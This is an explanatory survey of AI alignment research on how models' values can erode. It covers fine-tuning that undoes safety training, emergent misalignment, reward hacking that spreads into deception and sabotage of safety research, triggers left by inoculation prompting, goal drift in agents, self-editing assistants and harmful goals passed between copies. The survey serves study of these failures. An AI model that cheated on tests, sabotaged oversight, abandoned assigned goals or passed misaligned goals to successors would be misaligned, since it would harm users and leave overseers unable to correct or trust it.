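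Byrnes doesn't specify in his sketch what happens when "the humans will remain in control" becomes ambiguous, which he describes as a hard and open question. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about paperclips would make more of them. One commenter points out that MIRI's researchers had already considered preferences about whole histories, and Byrnes admits he had not read one of the relevant papers. Another wants him to write the proposal in mathematics and test it in a toy world, since MIRI had worked on the problem harder and more concretely without success. The sketch shows that the two kinds of preference can coexist, as they do in people, but gives no method for training a reliable mixture.

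Byrnes disagrees with Christiano about errors that an agent can't detect. Suppose each new version of an AI halves the errors it can find and adds 1 unit of new error. An error of 8 units falls to 5, then to 3.5, and settles near 2. But if the error is in the AI's idea of what it means for people to want something, the AI will use that idea to look for mistakes. If it finds nothing, the error will grow to 9, then 10. Byrnes has similar doubts about an AI's understanding of how people communicate and its inclination to monitor itself. He is unsure whether a wish to help would correct itself, but leans towards thinking it would not.

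*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a related argument about developers. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm in ten years. Once the builders have fixed the leaks and drag they find on the lake, they learn little from further tests there and need a theory of how the ocean differs. AI developers have no such theory, and when they train a bad behaviour away, they may only have taught the system to pass the test. The essay concludes that corrigibility produced this way is almost certain to fail once an AGI has done extensive research and helped to redesign itself. The author bases that estimate on imagined lists of hidden flaws and admits that these could exaggerate the risk.

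A commenter asks why an AI could not report a problem just as it begins to encounter it. The author concedes that it could if the change is gradual, for example if the AI slowly comes to know more than its overseer and stops consulting them. Other changes would be too sudden, such as when the AI realizes on reflection that it does not endorse one of its habits. The basin argument is therefore more plausible for slow changes that the AI can recognize and still wants to report.

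*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether developers must solve the hardest version of the problem. It argues that safe AIs don't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see them pursue with extreme force. It expresses less concern than Yudkowsky does, particularly about AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. He agrees with Christiano that an almost corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, but doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would produce corrigibility automatically. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says essentially no experiments have followed from his proposal, and he knows of no benchmarks or training runs that test it.

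## Preserving values through further training

An AI system can lose a good value while it trains on something unrelated. Suppose the kitchen robot rates speaking up about a broken plate by two features, b for "this concerns a breakage" and i for "this interrupts somebody":

$$V = w_b\,b + w_i\,i$$

Both weights are 2, so telling the family is worth 4, and the robot rates hiding the pieces at −1. Its programmers then train it for office work. Nothing breaks in the training office, but the staff dislike interruptions, so every trivial question scores −4. A trivial question has b = 0 and i = 1, so training changes w<sub>i</sub> from 2 to −4. The robot now behaves well in the office. But when it returns to the kitchen and drops a plate, telling the family is worth 2 − 4 = −2, which is less than −1, so it hides the pieces.

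This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the two jobs share a weight. Weights of 8 and −4 would have worked for both jobs, since telling the family would still be worth 4. The office training did not reach these weights because none of its cases involved a breakage, so no error ever changed w<sub>b</sub>.

The programmers could protect the robot's honesty by freezing w<sub>i</sub> at 2, but the robot would then keep interrupting the office staff. Researchers call the ability to keep old lessons stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Most protections against forgetting gain stability by giving up some plasticity. The choice is harder with a language model, because its developers can't identify the weights that hold its honesty. A larger model doesn't clearly help, since Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget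 more.

### Safety training lost by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave early evidence that further training can weaken a model's safety training. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, undid much of that training. Ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened it, though less. One plausible reason is that such data shows a model complying with every request.

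That model is now several generations old, but the problem persists. Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose comparison of protections comes later in this section, still saw heavy losses when they trained a newer model on six sets of preferences in a row.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides making a model forget a value, further training can seem to replace it with a bad one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because the model's behaviour was far worse and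 broader than anything in the training data.

The insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues also trained models on examples in which the assistant wrote the same kind of code after the user requested it for educational purposes, and they found no emergent misalignment.

The leading explanation is that a language model can play many characters, and training on bad behaviour makes a bad character more likely. OpenAI says that narrow training of this kind selects for harmful personas, which then determine behaviour in many domains. For example, suppose a model plays a careful assistant with probability 0.999 and a malicious one with probability 0.001, and the malicious one is 100 times as likely to write insecure code without a warning. If training followed Bayes' rule, two examples of such code would change the odds from 999 to 1 against the malicious character to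 about 10 to 1 in its favour. Real training changes the odds much more slowly. The same reasoning explains why the educational version looked harmless, since a careful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

Some evidence from model activations supports this account. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on different bad data developed similar directions for misalignment in their activations. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others.

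*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) adds a reason why training finds the general solution. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but its trainers have to penalise changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, a model that is bad in general fits the data better than a narrowly bad one for the same amount of change to the weights. The two explanations are compatible, since training could easily strengthen a ready-made character.

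Owain Evans, who took part in the original experiments, is less sure that characters explain everything. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in language models operates through personas, but thinks some of the drive to maximize reward may not be fully part of the assistant persona. If so, a developer could repair the character without removing that drive.

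### From contrived data to ordinary training

Models learn to cheat when developers train them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with imperfect tests, which is a more realistic situation than deliberate training on sabotaged code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had actually used. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Later safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks, where it used tools on its own.

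What a language model reads about AI may affect how it behaves, because the model doesn't store beliefs and desires separately. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who trained models on synthetic documents about misaligned AI and saw more misaligned behaviour afterwards. Training on documents about aligned AI may reduce it.

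Training that continues after release gives developers less control over these effects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that before release, a company can remove environments that teach bad habits, but afterwards the data comes from whatever jobs customers give the agent, and doing well at those jobs becomes the new training objective. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It also cites a study in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

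*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that reinforcement learning is usually the last stage that makes a model substantially more capable, so any drift in its character at that stage happens when the model is most able to act on it. This is an argument from a forum post, and it doesn't show how large the drift is.

Some newer evidence is more reassuring. A bad trait might grow if each version of a model learned from the previous version's output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests this by giving a model some trait, then training it for several rounds to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. In one version, the weights carry over from round to round, as they would in continual learning. Overall, the later rounds mostly did not make the trait stronger ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes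 nothing further). Values can also drift in other ways, and the result provides little evidence about an environment that rewards something new in each round.

### Replaying earlier lessons

The simplest protection is to keep some of the old training data and mix it with the new. If the robot's programmers include a few of the old breakage examples in the office training, each one produces an error whenever telling the family is worth less than 4. The weights then move to 8 and −4, and the robot can do both jobs.

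Replay preserves the network's behaviour on the stored examples, but it requires storing them and training on them again. Sometimes developers no longer have the data, or privacy rules prevent them from keeping it. Where replay is possible, it can make a large difference. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small networks to follow rules of conduct, then put them in a "sandbox", a later environment that did not reward such conduct. Networks with full replay kept following the rules. Without replay, the probability of a violation rose above 0.99 after an average of 3.5 exposures to the sandbox per situation. The networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the figure mainly shows how quickly a network can lose learned behaviour without replay.

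Adding good data is less reliable when the new data contains something bad. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the same questions came with an instruction to put the answer in a template that looked like Python code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%.

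Another set of recipes contained poison only in the fish dishes. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisoned gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, the model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time. The good data had taught it to behave well in some contexts, but it had still learned to behave badly in others.

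Retraining a misaligned model on good examples can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier found that a few hundred such examples could apparently restore a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained hints of code.

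These experiments used models that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones, and the rates may be different for models of late 2026. Mixing had the same effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Adding more insecure code sometimes lowered the misalignment rate on a particular question while raising the average, so a single score can hide differences between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark that breaks emergent misalignment into parts.

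### Penalties on changed outputs

Developers can also penalize a model for answering differently from an earlier version. They already do this when they train on human ratings, using the KL divergence from an earlier policy, D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π₀), as the penalty. This constrains the model's behaviour rather than its weights, so the network's internals can change as long as its answers stay similar. Developers have to keep a copy of the old model and run it during training.

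Which values the penalty protects depends on the situations designers use to compare the old and new models. If they compare the robot's ratings only in the office, the penalty makes it harder to teach the intended lesson about interruptions. It also doesn't protect the robot's ratings in the broken plate case, because no plate breaks in the office. If they use stored kitchen scenes instead, the penalty works much like replay, but with the old model's answers in place of the original labels. The experiment that kept misalignment narrow shows that such a penalty can work when its designers know which other situations to include.

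### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2016, protects weights instead of outputs. It doesn't need the old data during the new training. After the first job, the developers record each weight θ<sub>i</sub>* and estimate how much it mattered. They then add a penalty to the error on the new job:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

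F<sub>i</sub> is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the network's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in weight i. λ sets how much the old task counts. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 if F = 10, but only 0.05 if F = 0.1. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, most strongly where the old task depended on it most.

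In the robot's case, office training tries to move w<sub>i</sub> from 2 to −4. If the error on the new job is ½(w<sub>i</sub> + 4)², the combined minimum is at

$$w_i = \frac{-4 + 2F}{1 + F}$$

With F = 10, w<sub>i</sub> falls only to about 1.45. Telling the family is still worth 3.45, but the robot has learned almost nothing about interruptions. With F = 0.1, w<sub>i</sub> falls to about −3.45, so telling the family is worth −1.45 and the robot hides the plate.

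No value of F leads to the good solution of 8 and −4, because EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately. Lowering w<sub>i</sub> by 6 while raising w<sub>b</sub> by 6 would leave the value of telling unchanged, yet EWC penalizes both changes. Using the full Fisher matrix would account for the two changes canceling out, but for a model with 7 billion weights that matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

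### A comparison on six sets of preferences

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several of these protections on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it in turn on six datasets covering instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another language model graded the answers. "Change on earlier tasks" is the average difference between a task's score just after the model learned it and its score at the end of training.

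| Method | What it tries to hold fixed | Change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| Replay | answers on a sample of old data | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| EWC | weights that mattered before | −11.82 | 46.15 |
| Learned prompts | the model's own weights | +3.26 | 34.04 |
| LifeAlign | old answers and the directions of earlier updates | +1.31 | 57.42 |
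| All six datasets at once | not applicable | not applicable | 57.01 |

The learned-prompt method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains short strings of numbers that go in front of each request. It forgot nothing on average but had the lowest final score, so its stability came with less ability to learn new tasks. EWC seems to have forgotten more than plain fine-tuning, yet its final score was much higher. Forgetting is measured from each task's own starting score, so a model that learned a task better has more to lose. A developer who looked only at forgetting would choose learned prompts despite their low final score.

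All the methods had a second stage that penalized distance from a reference model, so the results also show that this penalty was not enough by itself. The first stage, ordinary imitation of good answers, had no such penalty, and much of the damage may have happened there.

LifeAlign combines replay with two further ideas. It first reduces the pressure from examples that the model already gets right. Let σ be the probability the model implicitly gives to the preferred answer being better than the rejected one. The loss for that pair is

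$$-(1-\sigma)^2 \log \sigma$$

The factor (1 − σ)² is 0.81 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.01 when σ is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong, whether new or forgotten, and puts little weight on those it already gets right.

After training on each dataset, the method also edits the weight change before accepting it. It splits the change into a part along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them, then halves the first part. If the only earlier update was along the first axis and the new change is (3, 4), the edited change is (1.5, 4). Performance on earlier tasks changed by −4.47 with only the altered loss and by −0.01 with only the edited updates, so most of the benefit came from the editing.

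Li and colleagues describe the halved part as conflicting with earlier learning. But the method would also halve the first part of (−3, 4), even though one of the two changes continues the earlier update and the other reverses it. The results are still good, and they held up on a Llama model and when the order of the datasets was reversed. On a Mistral model, the method still lost 1.74 points on earlier tasks.

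Over a long enough sequence of datasets, the replay store would also lose the examples that taught the model its first values, such as honesty. The store has a fixed size, takes in 20% of each new dataset, and discards the oldest examples first when it is full.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Some training methods cause less forgetting even without measures designed to prevent it. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it imitates answers from elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting correlated closely with how far the new policy had moved from the old one, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

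Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot and has to learn to clear a desk. At first, 30% of its attempts succeed and include a question to the owner, 10% succeed without a question, and 60% fail. Two kinds of training could make every attempt succeed. On-policy learning that scales up both kinds of success by the same factor leaves the robot asking 75% of the time. If the robot instead imitates a different robot that never asks, it stops asking. The distance from the old policy is ln(1/0.4), about 0.92, in the first case and ln(1/0.1), about 2.30, in the second. On-policy learning preserved the habit of asking because most of the robot's own successes already included a question.

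The drawback of training a model on its own attempts is that it must sometimes succeed before it can learn, and producing all those attempts takes computation. Jackson and colleagues give another reason to prefer a model's own recent data. They retrain Composer every few hours, partly so that it learns from the current version's answers, and they think older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

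None of this protects a model from a bad reward. Composer was learning on-policy when it learned to issue broken commands, and so was Anthropic's model when it learned to cheat. On-policy learning favours small changes, but learning to cheat may be a small change if cheating is close to what the model already does.

### Steering and inoculation during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) describes preventative steering, which tries to keep bad training data from shifting a model's overall character. Trainers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice, and add it while the model trains. Suppose the new data would push the activation in that direction up by 3. If the trainers already add 3, the weights don't have to change to produce it. After training, they remove the addition, and the model should return to its old character.

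The trainers have to know in advance which trait the data will encourage, and they need a direction that represents it accurately. A concept's direction can also rotate as the model learns, so one found before training may be less accurate by the end. Steering too strongly can make the model worse at the task.

Inoculation prompting does something similar by adding an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on these coding tests is allowed. A careful assistant could have produced the examples under that instruction, so they are weaker evidence of a malicious character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this stopped cheating from spreading into general misalignment, and Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

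Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave behind a trigger for misaligned behaviour. They tested it with training data containing insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, or obvious lies. The models all behaved well on ordinary prompts, but misaligned behaviour returned when a prompt contained the inoculating instruction, a harmless instruction of a similar form, or even one that meant the opposite. They also re-examined the models trained on insecure code for educational purposes, which had seemed safe in 2025. The GPT-4.1 versions became significantly misaligned when a prompt mentioned education in the way the training data had.

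The triggers were weaker but still worked when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, both of which are likely in Anthropic's production training. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the methods useful because they often lowered the rate of bad behaviour even with a trigger present.

Inoculation seems to depend on how the permission reaches the model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from cheating. Filtering the training data doesn't solve the problem either. According to Qureshi's summary, a model can combine examples that each look harmless and infer a bad character from them.

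### Repeating character training

Developers could keep teaching the values they want instead of trying to prevent every loss of those values. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* defines character training as training that builds traits, values and manner into a model's weights, so that they underlie every conversation. Character training uses ordinary methods, but companies have published little about how they apply them.

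*A list of research directions in character training* describes a public recipe with two stages. First, a stronger model answers after reading a constitution, a written account of the desired character, and the model in training learns to prefer those answers. Then the model trains on texts in which it reflects on the constitution or discusses it with a copy of itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) tested how firmly such a character holds by putting an ordinary assistant's answer into a conversation and asking the trained model to continue. Across eleven personas, models trained with both stages usually returned to their trained character, scoring between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 on three models. Models trained with only the first stage slipped back into the ordinary assistant more often.

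This is resistance to a misleading conversation, which is different from resistance to further training. A more ambitious result from OpenAI has the same limitation. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved good behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If good traits generalize as widely as bad ones, a little repeated training might do a lot to preserve them. But OpenAI is describing its own method, and pressure from a hostile user does not change a model's weights.

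*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a small amount of character training every day before redeploying it, following the pattern of Cursor's frequent updates. Jackson and colleagues describe no character training for Composer, and nobody seems to have published a test of the idea. Daily training could help because small losses compound. A model updated every five hours gets about 1,750 updates a year. If each update weakened its honesty by 0.1%, only about 17% would be left after a year, although no single update would look alarming. If a daily session restored half of the lost honesty, it would settle at about 99%.

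That calculation assumes that the losses are small and regular and that the sessions undo them. A change that appears only with a trigger might survive every session, as one survived 10,000 good conversations in the work of Dubiński and colleagues. The sessions also use computation and may slow down the learning that customers pay for. The post leaves open whether a method that works well for teaching new skills after release will work equally well for values. It argues that bounding the updates would be safer still, because a model then couldn't move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, but it predicts that the hardest research tasks will create pressure for unbounded updates.

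### Old cases and new ones

All of these methods preserve something about the past, usually how the agent behaved in cases its trainers thought to keep. That may not determine how it will behave in new cases. Suppose the robot has learned, by luck, a weight of 10 for dirty dishes and 0 for things on the table. Later training could swap the two weights without changing its rating of any replayed dish, since every one was both dirty and on the table. Replay would show no loss, but the robot would start loading laptops left on the table into the dishwasher.

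EWC would resist that change, because it keeps the weights themselves close to their earlier values. But if the robot had started with 0 and 10, EWC would protect the mistake just as strongly. Repeated character training might do better if it includes fresh, varied cases, since trainers could add laptops and toddlers as they learn about them. They would then be teaching the robot how to extend its value, and would face the difficulties of deciding which extension is right.

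Replayed examples can also go out of date. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. For example, a network that learned "cat" from pictures of kittens will keep replaying those pictures even after the cats it must recognize have grown up. The paper's method compares the network's uncertainty on new pictures of a class with its uncertainty on old ones. If the difference is large enough, it removes the old pictures from the store and adds a few new ones. The method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch on newly labelled pictures, with far less labelling and computation.

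The method can detect that cats look different, but it can miss a change in values when everything looks the same. Suppose the family used to want leftovers thrown away and now wants them kept. The leftovers haven't changed, so the robot is no more uncertain than before, and the store still contains confident instructions to throw them away. Somebody has to tell the robot that the old labels no longer apply.

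### When people's preferences change

Li and colleagues call the task of following people's preferences as they change "lifelong alignment". Their formal objective is for a model to satisfy the preferences in the latest dataset while keeping those in all the earlier ones. This works if the preferences are compatible. If they contradict each other, the objective looks for a compromise that nobody asked for. Suppose the robot replays 20 old examples in favour of throwing leftovers away and sees 80 new ones in favour of keeping them. If p is its probability of preferring to throw them away, it maximizes

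$$20 \log p + 80 \log (1-p)$$

The maximum is at p = 0.2. The robot will keep favouring the bin one time in five because it treats a change of mind as a disagreement between two groups of people.

The experiment did not test how a model handles changed preferences, because its six datasets cover different subjects and no one in them changes their mind. If an earlier preference had lapsed, a high score for remembering it would count against the model.

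Developers therefore need to decide which values further training may change. *Alignment by Socialization* recommends building in a prohibition when the designers are sure that people will never want something. If they are less sure, the agent should learn the rule from experience, starting out as confident in it as the designers are. The family's view on leftovers could then change within a week, while the robot's refusal to poison anyone would stay fixed. The paper also recommends that this learning continue after deployment. But it finds that if the designers are unsure of a rule and a single violation would end the deployment, no design is certain to survive.

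The agent may also have caused the new preference itself. If the robot loses points whenever the family complains about a mess, it could stop the complaints by tidying better or by gradually getting the family used to the mess. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that several existing training methods can reward a system for influencing what people want. The robot has a reason to change what the family wants if it always follows their latest preference, but always keeping their first one would leave them stuck with instructions they gave years ago.

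Replay can't distinguish these cases because it stores what people chose but not why. The instruction should lapse when the family buys a new fridge if they stopped keeping leftovers because the old one was broken, but not if they stopped because a child had an allergy. Recording the reasons would help. So would asking the family again from time to time, although if the robot has already influenced them, they may sincerely say they like things as they are.

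## Value change through memory and reflection

A language-model agent can come to favour different actions without further training, as the kitchen robot did when notes about saving time displaced its note about cracked plates. An agent's effective values are whatever its weights and the text it works from together lead it to favour. Because most agents now learn through text, developers who protect only the weights do not prevent this kind of change.

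The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The agent may learn unwanted behaviour from a job that rewards it, revise its values by reasoning about them, or pick up values from other copies. Experiments show that jobs and other copies can change an agent's values, at least in staged settings. Support for change through reasoning still comes mostly from argument. A long session can also draw an agent away from its goal before it has saved anything to memory.

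### Goal drift in long sessions

Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned objective. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

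Each quarter, the agent traded stocks while receiving messages that favored the other goal. News articles described the fund's troubles or its competitors' success, and stakeholders emailed complaints. If the agent gave in, it then saw articles praising the fund's strategy. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. They were most effective when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by presenting profits as a way to help pension funds.

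The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such messages:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here φ<sub>e</sub> is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure, and φ<sub>b</sub> is the same share in the baseline run. An agent with a share of 80% in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With the emissions goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

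In a harder test, the agent first pursued profits for a while as a means of later cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its emissions goal in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In general, the agents were more likely to keep stocks that conflicted with their goal than to buy more of them.

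Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with equally long filler text, most models drifted much less, so length alone does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

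Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over the fund after giving them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer record that included a change of goals. Several other models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold the fund's old stocks. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

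An agent that reads last week's log at the start of a session is in a similar position to these models. But the goal in both studies came from a prompt, so the drift shows that an instruction lost influence and is weaker evidence about values learned in training.

### Instructions against trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied what happens when an instruction conflicts with a value the model probably learned in training. They gave coding agents a file of project rules that favoured one value over another. For example, one file required the agent to send out raw user records because they were more useful, while another required it to anonymize them. The agent then handled 12 programming requests in random order. In some runs, the code comments contained arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's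 friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach. After each request, a program checked whether the agent had broken the rule.

The researchers tested each pair of values in both directions and ran each condition ten times per model. Drift is asymmetric if an agent abandons one value for the other more readily than the reverse.

| Rule favours → comments favour | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
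|---|---|---|---|
| Utility → privacy | nearly always broke the rule | strong drift | some lapses, none deliberate |
| Privacy → utility | almost no drift | almost no drift | deliberate violations |
| Convenience → security | rising violations | rising violations | rising violations even without comments |
| Security → convenience | little drift | little drift | little drift |
| Efficiency → security | 100% violations by the ninth step | little drift | little drift |

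GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave up utility for privacy, but not the reverse. Without the comments, GPT-5 mini never broke the utility rule. Some of the violations without comments in the convenience test may have been mistakes, because a second language model that looked for clear intent did not classify them as deliberate.

These results are partly reassuring because when GPT-5 mini broke a rule, it usually acted on a trained value that its developers would want it to have, even as the instruction lost influence. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It told users that it was exporting full records "without anonymization" because they would be useful. But a model that readily acts on security concerns is also easy to mislead, because anyone who can add a comment to the code can invent a security problem and stop the agent from following a legitimate instruction. All three pairs of values involved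 safety in some way, so the results may not extend to conflicts such as speed against readability.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Suppose a family praises its kitchen robot for texting the babysitter everything she needs, including the alarm code. The robot saves a rule, "always send visitors full access details", and later texts the code to a man delivering a fridge. The rule looked sensible when the robot wrote it, but it made the robot less protective of the family's privacy, a change nobody asked for.

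*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could change themselves. In each test, an assistant could rewrite its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. It worked for a fictional user with 89 files of emails, appointments, bank records and other data. It first did ordinary tasks and received feedback on how well it did them, but none on safety. The researchers then blocked further changes and gave it tasks in which a saved lesson could do harm. A second assistant, which could not save changes, did the same tasks.

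In the main results, the assistants that had changed themselves failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged ones failed none. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a program had searched for tasks that only the changed assistants failed. Across all the candidate tasks, the changed assistants failed 32.2% of 3,435 attempts and the unchanged ones failed 24.3% of the same number. These tasks also came from a search for failures, so neither rate estimates how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

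In the selected tests, changed tools and skills led to failure most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One assistant built a tool that blacked out private details only on request, instead of by default. Memory failures often happened because an assistant saved a fact without saving when it applied. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent repeatedly summarizes its notes. The robot might shorten "they dislike wasting food, but throw out anything the dog has licked" to "never throw food away".

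An agent can also build up bad habits by saving whatever people liked. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that agents extract shortcuts from past work that went well or pleased users, although such success is often a poor guide to what people really want. Suppose the robot starts with equal numbers of careful jobs and shortcuts, and the family praises 60% of the careful jobs and 80% of the shortcuts. If the robot saves only the praised jobs and imitates them in proportion, the odds in favour of shortcuts rise by a third each round. After ten rounds it takes shortcuts about 95% of the time, though its weights haven't changed.

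Agents that edit themselves do not always change their values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs, starting from an empty prompt. Stroganov told them to make themselves better, make themselves happier, or do whatever they liked. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models. These values remained through a run of 101 revisions by GPT-4o, although each revision typically replaced about 30% of the words. When GPT-4o compared answers from before and after 20 of these revisions without knowing which was which, it never reliably preferred either.

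When GPT-4o tried to make itself happier, however, its prompts had stopped mentioning that it was an AI by the tenth revision. Stroganov also measured mainly the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models would behave. His models had no users to please, while the assistants in *SEABench* earned good feedback for completing tasks. The difference in results is therefore consistent with pressure from a job changing behaviour more than self-editing does, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

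### Spread between copies

Several copies of a coding agent can work on one project and share a file of instructions. Anything one copy saves to the file then becomes part of the others' context. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents that learn on the job will share more of their memory, because it would be inefficient for each copy to learn every lesson separately.

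Values have already spread between chatbots indirectly. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online, which other people can use to call up the same persona. With shared memory, values can spread without anyone being persuaded. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents harmful goals, and every model they tested sometimes passed such a goal to a later agent through saved notes. This happened less often when the first agent's prompt gave it only values, with no instruction to act on them or pass them on. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets incident reports from 2026 as examples of the same process. In these reports, agents improvised a shared message board, and later agents accepted an earlier one's mistaken idea of how their task was scored.

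Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, argues that values are especially likely to spread if they make an agent seek long-term influence. For example, a robot that wants worktops kept tidy for the next fifty years has a reason to write to its successors, but one that only wants them tidy tonight does not. Mallen considers most influence-seeking values dangerous, so the values most likely to spread would also be among the worst.

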